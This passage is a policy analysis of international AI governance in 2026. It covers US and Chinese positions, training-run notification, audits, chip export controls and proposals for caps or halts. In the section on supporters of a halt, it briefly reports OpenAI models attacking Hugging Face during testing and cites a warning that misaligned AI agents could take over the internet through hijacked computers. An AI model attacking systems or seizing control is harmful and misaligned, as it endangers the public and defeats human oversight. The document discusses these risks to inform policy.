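President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States totally rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He repeated the point on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, but news organisations reported the key sentence differently. In Bloomberg's version, printed in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), he opposed "any form of robust regulation". In Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), he opposed "globalist regulation". Opposition to any robust regulation would rule out a strong domestic law, while opposition to globalist regulation leaves room for a national notification duty. An international audit backed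 by trade penalties looks unacceptable under either wording.

Trump does accept some limits. In the same speech he said AI has "some bad elements" that need very careful management. Earlier in November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. A notice that doesn't delay training would meet that condition more easily than a licence or a waiting period.

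The administration already restricts access to technology. Business Standard reports that a new Commerce Department rule would require American licences for advanced chips at data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule is meant to keep computing power from China and other rivals, not to reward countries with good safety rules.

A new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Bills not passed by then, which may include the FRONTIER Act, will lapse unless members reintroduce them. The new members' views on notification are hard to predict, but chips will probably get more attention than audits. In November, China hawks in Congress were pressing for stricter export controls after an alleged espionage scandal at Nvidia. The FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties, so a domestic reporting duty seems possible. Consent to foreign auditors would be much harder to win,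 and a formal treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

### What China has said

China already requires companies to register some AI services with the government. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Much of the assessment concerns political content. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

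The filing duty depends on who will use a service, not on how much compute went into the model. The measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory could complete a very large run for internal use without filing. China therefore has a regulator with staff, powers and experience of examining models, but the measures do not provide the notice that the Beijing scientists wanted. A framework from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, comes closer, though it is guidance and not law. It has a separate tier for advanced systems near 10^26 FLOP, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy.

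China presents itself abroad as a supporter of common rules. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it backed talks on an international AI institution within the United Nations. It also opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). China could therefore support a universal body and still object strongly to a club that withheld chips from non-members.

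Xi Jinping's statements are friendly but general. During his state visit to Washington in September, he said the two countries compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate (People's Daily, *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties*, 2026). In Shenzhen, he called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

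The dispute over chips affects all of this, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that it was still unresolved after the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. After their May summit, an analysis from Fudan University cited reports that trade negotiators were now coordinating the AI talks, and predicted that the talks would centre on export controls and the governance of models. This gives the talks a regular channel, but it also lets China ask for chips in return for safety commitments. American officials who see the controls as a matter of national security are unlikely to agree to that trade.

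### Europe and the countries that buy their AI

The European Union has a notification duty and can close its market to a dangerous model, so it needs the least new law. It is less united on international verification. The European Commission supported the September appeal, but France, home of the developer Mistral AI, did not sign. The EU also depends on American models and has to weigh the threat of American tariffs.

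Countries that import most of their AI have different priorities. According to GCSP, India and much of the Global South care mainly about who can use frontier models and on what terms. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the UN General Assembly in September that AI and large technology companies needed regulation. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked the leading AI countries to share information about emerging risks and called for a multilateral framework to manage them. Importing countries could accept common rules fairly easily if the rules came with access to the technology.

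### Contacts between Washington and Beijing

The main result of the September summit was an agreement to keep talking. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced the same two steps but used "super intelligence" in place of "AI". Neither government's text mentions training runs, audits or market access. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

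Press reports compared the incident channel to a nuclear hotline, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A week before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would also use the dialogue to share testing methods (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After the meeting, he said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That agreement matters for safety, but neither side learns from it what the other is training.

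The United States and China could use the same channel for advance notices. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests. The notices gave the date and location of a launch without revealing the missile's design. Notices between the United States and China would build confidence more slowly, because an unannounced training run might go undetected for months, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union could see each other's launches.

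Private groups have tried to define what the two sides might agree on. In July 2026 the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank based in Mumbai, published *The Essential Convergence*, a plan limited to four extreme risks: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. It suggests heightened scrutiny for systems trained with roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP or more, testing before deployment, and incident reports within about 72 hours. According to GCSP, a system would also need capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art to qualify for this scrutiny. Nobody can demonstrate those capabilities before training, so this test could not trigger advance notice. The compute range would also exclude most of Anthropic's 2026 models, unless the reviews the group recommends lowered the range.

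The group thinks agreement is emerging because governments worry about the same dangers. That is encouraging, but much of the group's evidence is company frameworks, guidance and draft bills, and none of its three measures ties trade to an audit.

Building Global Consensus on AI Guardrails, a research project that began in Beijing in January 2026, is at an earlier stage. *Global research project on AI guardrails launched in Beijing* (Zhang, 2026) reports that scholars from China, the United States and other countries took part in the launch, and that two of the speakers lead a Peking University institute. The project is meant to compare existing guardrails, find where countries agree and propose ways to put common rules into practice. It may give negotiators useful drafts, but it doesn't commit the US or Chinese government to anything.

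### Three routes to an agreement

Governments could begin with the two leading AI powers, with a group of willing markets, or with a body open to every state.

| Route | Needed at the start | Main strength | Likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China first | A narrow subject that benefits both, and some way to check declarations | Covers most frontier developers | A trade dispute or suspected cheating ends the talks |
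| Club of willing markets | A common standard, and enough buyers or chip suppliers to matter | Can start without universal consent | Members give way to tariffs, or a large market stays open |
| Universal body | Broad agreement on its powers, budget and voting rules | Most legitimate in the eyes of smaller states | Leading states stay out, or members weaken the standard to keep them in |

An agreement between the United States and China could start with notices of the largest training runs at declared sites, where verification is most practical. Market penalties would add little at this stage, because neither country could shut out the other's AI without provoking retaliation. Even a successful agreement might leave other countries with rules they had no part in writing. If the agreement also protected the two countries' lead in AI, countries that import AI would have good reason to refuse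 the rules.

A club of states could require its members to adopt a notification duty and recognise one another's audits. The EU is the obvious core. But without the United States, the club would regulate mostly foreign developers, and its members would have to decide whether to shut out models their own businesses use. By the earlier calculation, one large market that stays open can be enough to make it profitable for developers to refuse to comply. The club would have a better chance if it offered members benefits first, such as shared test results or easier approval for their companies' products.

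The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance in August 2025. Either could help governments agree on what the dangers are, but neither can inspect a country or restrict its trade. A universal body with those powers would need the consent of the states it would constrain. If it depended on the Security Council for enforcement, the United States and China could each veto action against themselves.

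### Belfield's phased design

Belfield describes four institutions that governments could build in stages, mostly beginning with the United States and its allies:

1. National regulation. Companies first notify their government of frontier training runs. Later they submit risk assessments, and eventually they may need approval. Governments also tighten security requirements, audit large data centres and have outsiders test models before release.
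2. An International AI Agency. National AI safety institutes carry out joint evaluations and agree on safeguards. The agency then monitors whether countries comply, and finally tries out inspections of data centres.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement. Members register advanced chips, follow them from owner to owner and add security features. The export restrictions described earlier come only in the last phase.
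4. A joint AI project. The United States and its allies run a pilot, expand it if it works, and bring in the remaining frontier projects. Agreements with adversaries come last.

The order of these steps is sensible because governments gain experience with notices before they have to judge safety cases, and they know where chips are before they threaten to withhold them. Governments can also use access to chips to reward both domestic companies and other countries.

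Belfield wrote in September 2024 that the first steps had already been taken. Four months later, Trump revoked the US requirement to report large training runs, so the country that was supposed to lead the system no longer has the first phase in place. Belfield also expected the full system to take years or decades. By the time the allies were ready to negotiate, China might have enough chips of its own, and it would probably see the earlier phases as the kind of exclusive group it opposes. An earlier agreement with China on notification of training runs would reduce both problems.

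### The lead over rivals and the inspection of strategic industry

Bessent has put the American fear of delay most bluntly. In June he called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). On this view, even a small delay could have permanent consequences, because AI now helps build its successors and an early lead may grow. If the United States had a six-month lead and imposed a 60-day wait only on its own companies, it would lose a third of that lead. If China hid its largest runs, an agreement would slow only the countries that complied with it.

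This is a serious argument against one-sided waiting periods and caps, but a weak one against a short notification, which a company can file while it continues to prepare the run. A lead is also worth less if a rival can steal the model. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels. That level should stop most criminal groups and insiders but not the most capable states. A notification law could help preserve the lead by requiring companies to report how they protect their model weights.

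Governments may also object to outside inspection even if it causes no delay. A frontier laboratory may work for its country's armed forces, and an audit could reveal which projects the government values, where the computers are and how good the security is. Neither the United States nor China would readily let the other's nationals collect that information. Nuclear inspections offer only partial reassurance that states would accept such audits, because the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers choose which of their civilian facilities to open to inspectors.

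Auditing the national regulator instead of the laboratory exposes less confidential information. For data centres, Belfield describes a check in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips and learns only whether each chip is busy. These methods protect trade secrets fairly well, but they cannot satisfy a government that wants to keep a project's existence secret. Realistically, states would have to exempt such projects or go without an agreement.

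### Poorer states and a world with two technology blocs

A country without a frontier developer would have few training runs to declare, but certification could still harm it a great deal. If it joined a club and China then failed the audit, the country would have to stop buying Chinese AI services or risk losing its own certificate. Those services might be the cheapest available and the only ones that worked well in its main language. Richer countries would have written the standard, and their companies would gain the customers.

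Longer deadlines and technical help would not fully answer this objection, because they would not replace the service the country had lost. Members would also need to offer affordable access to certified models, much as the members of the Montreal Protocol paid for substitutes. Importing countries should vote on the standard too, since they would carry much of the burden of enforcing it.

Exclusion could also divide the world into two technology blocs, one buying American chips and models and the other buying Chinese ones. Each might set up its own certification system and accept only its own auditors. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times expect further American restrictions to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, each year of restrictions makes the threat of withholding chips less effective, and a separate bloc would have even less reason to share information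 about dangerous training runs.

Supporters can reply that the division has already begun without any safety agreement. Current American chip controls depend largely on whom the United States regards as a rival, so a country cannot get them lifted by regulating AI well. With certification, a country would at least know what it had to do to get chips. But this reply only works if exporters promise to sell to countries that pass.

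### Supporters of a cap or a halt

Other critics think the two measures are far too weak. A company could file an honest notice and still train a model that nobody can control, without breaking any rule before the damage occurred. Market penalties would then come too late to prevent it. MIRI therefore wants to ban large runs, and ControlAI wants governments to license them. In October 2025 a public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. Hinton and Bengio, who had signed the Beijing statement the year before, also signed this one.

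Events in 2026 have strengthened their case. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while still in testing. Amodei (2026) worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable and similarly misaligned group of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is even roughly right, a certification system that takes years to build would arrive too late. An audit could also do harm by persuading the public that officials had a dangerous technology under control.

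The best reply is that a cap would need many of the same measures, including the reports and chip register in MIRI's own draft. Governments that refuse to exchange short notices are also unlikely to accept a halt. Supporters of a halt can answer that a fixed limit is easier to inspect than the quality of a country's regulation, and that falling compute needs make each year of delay more harmful. This is a strong reason to design a notification system so that officials can impose a limit quickly and already have the legal power to stop a run.

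### Support from developers and their staff

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* shows that many people inside AI companies want governments to be able to slow development. A notification system could be one of the tools they want built, but the letter does not endorse notification or call for governments to exclude countries from markets.

Amodei's September essay proposes evaluators inside companies first, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments as far as verification allows. He says that pacing does not mean halting training. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed his call.

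Companies have also supported much less demanding measures. When six of them signed the White House accord in September, Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Developers have more reason to accept a notification duty than certification of their country, because they could lose foreign customers if their country failed an audit, even if they had been careful themselves.
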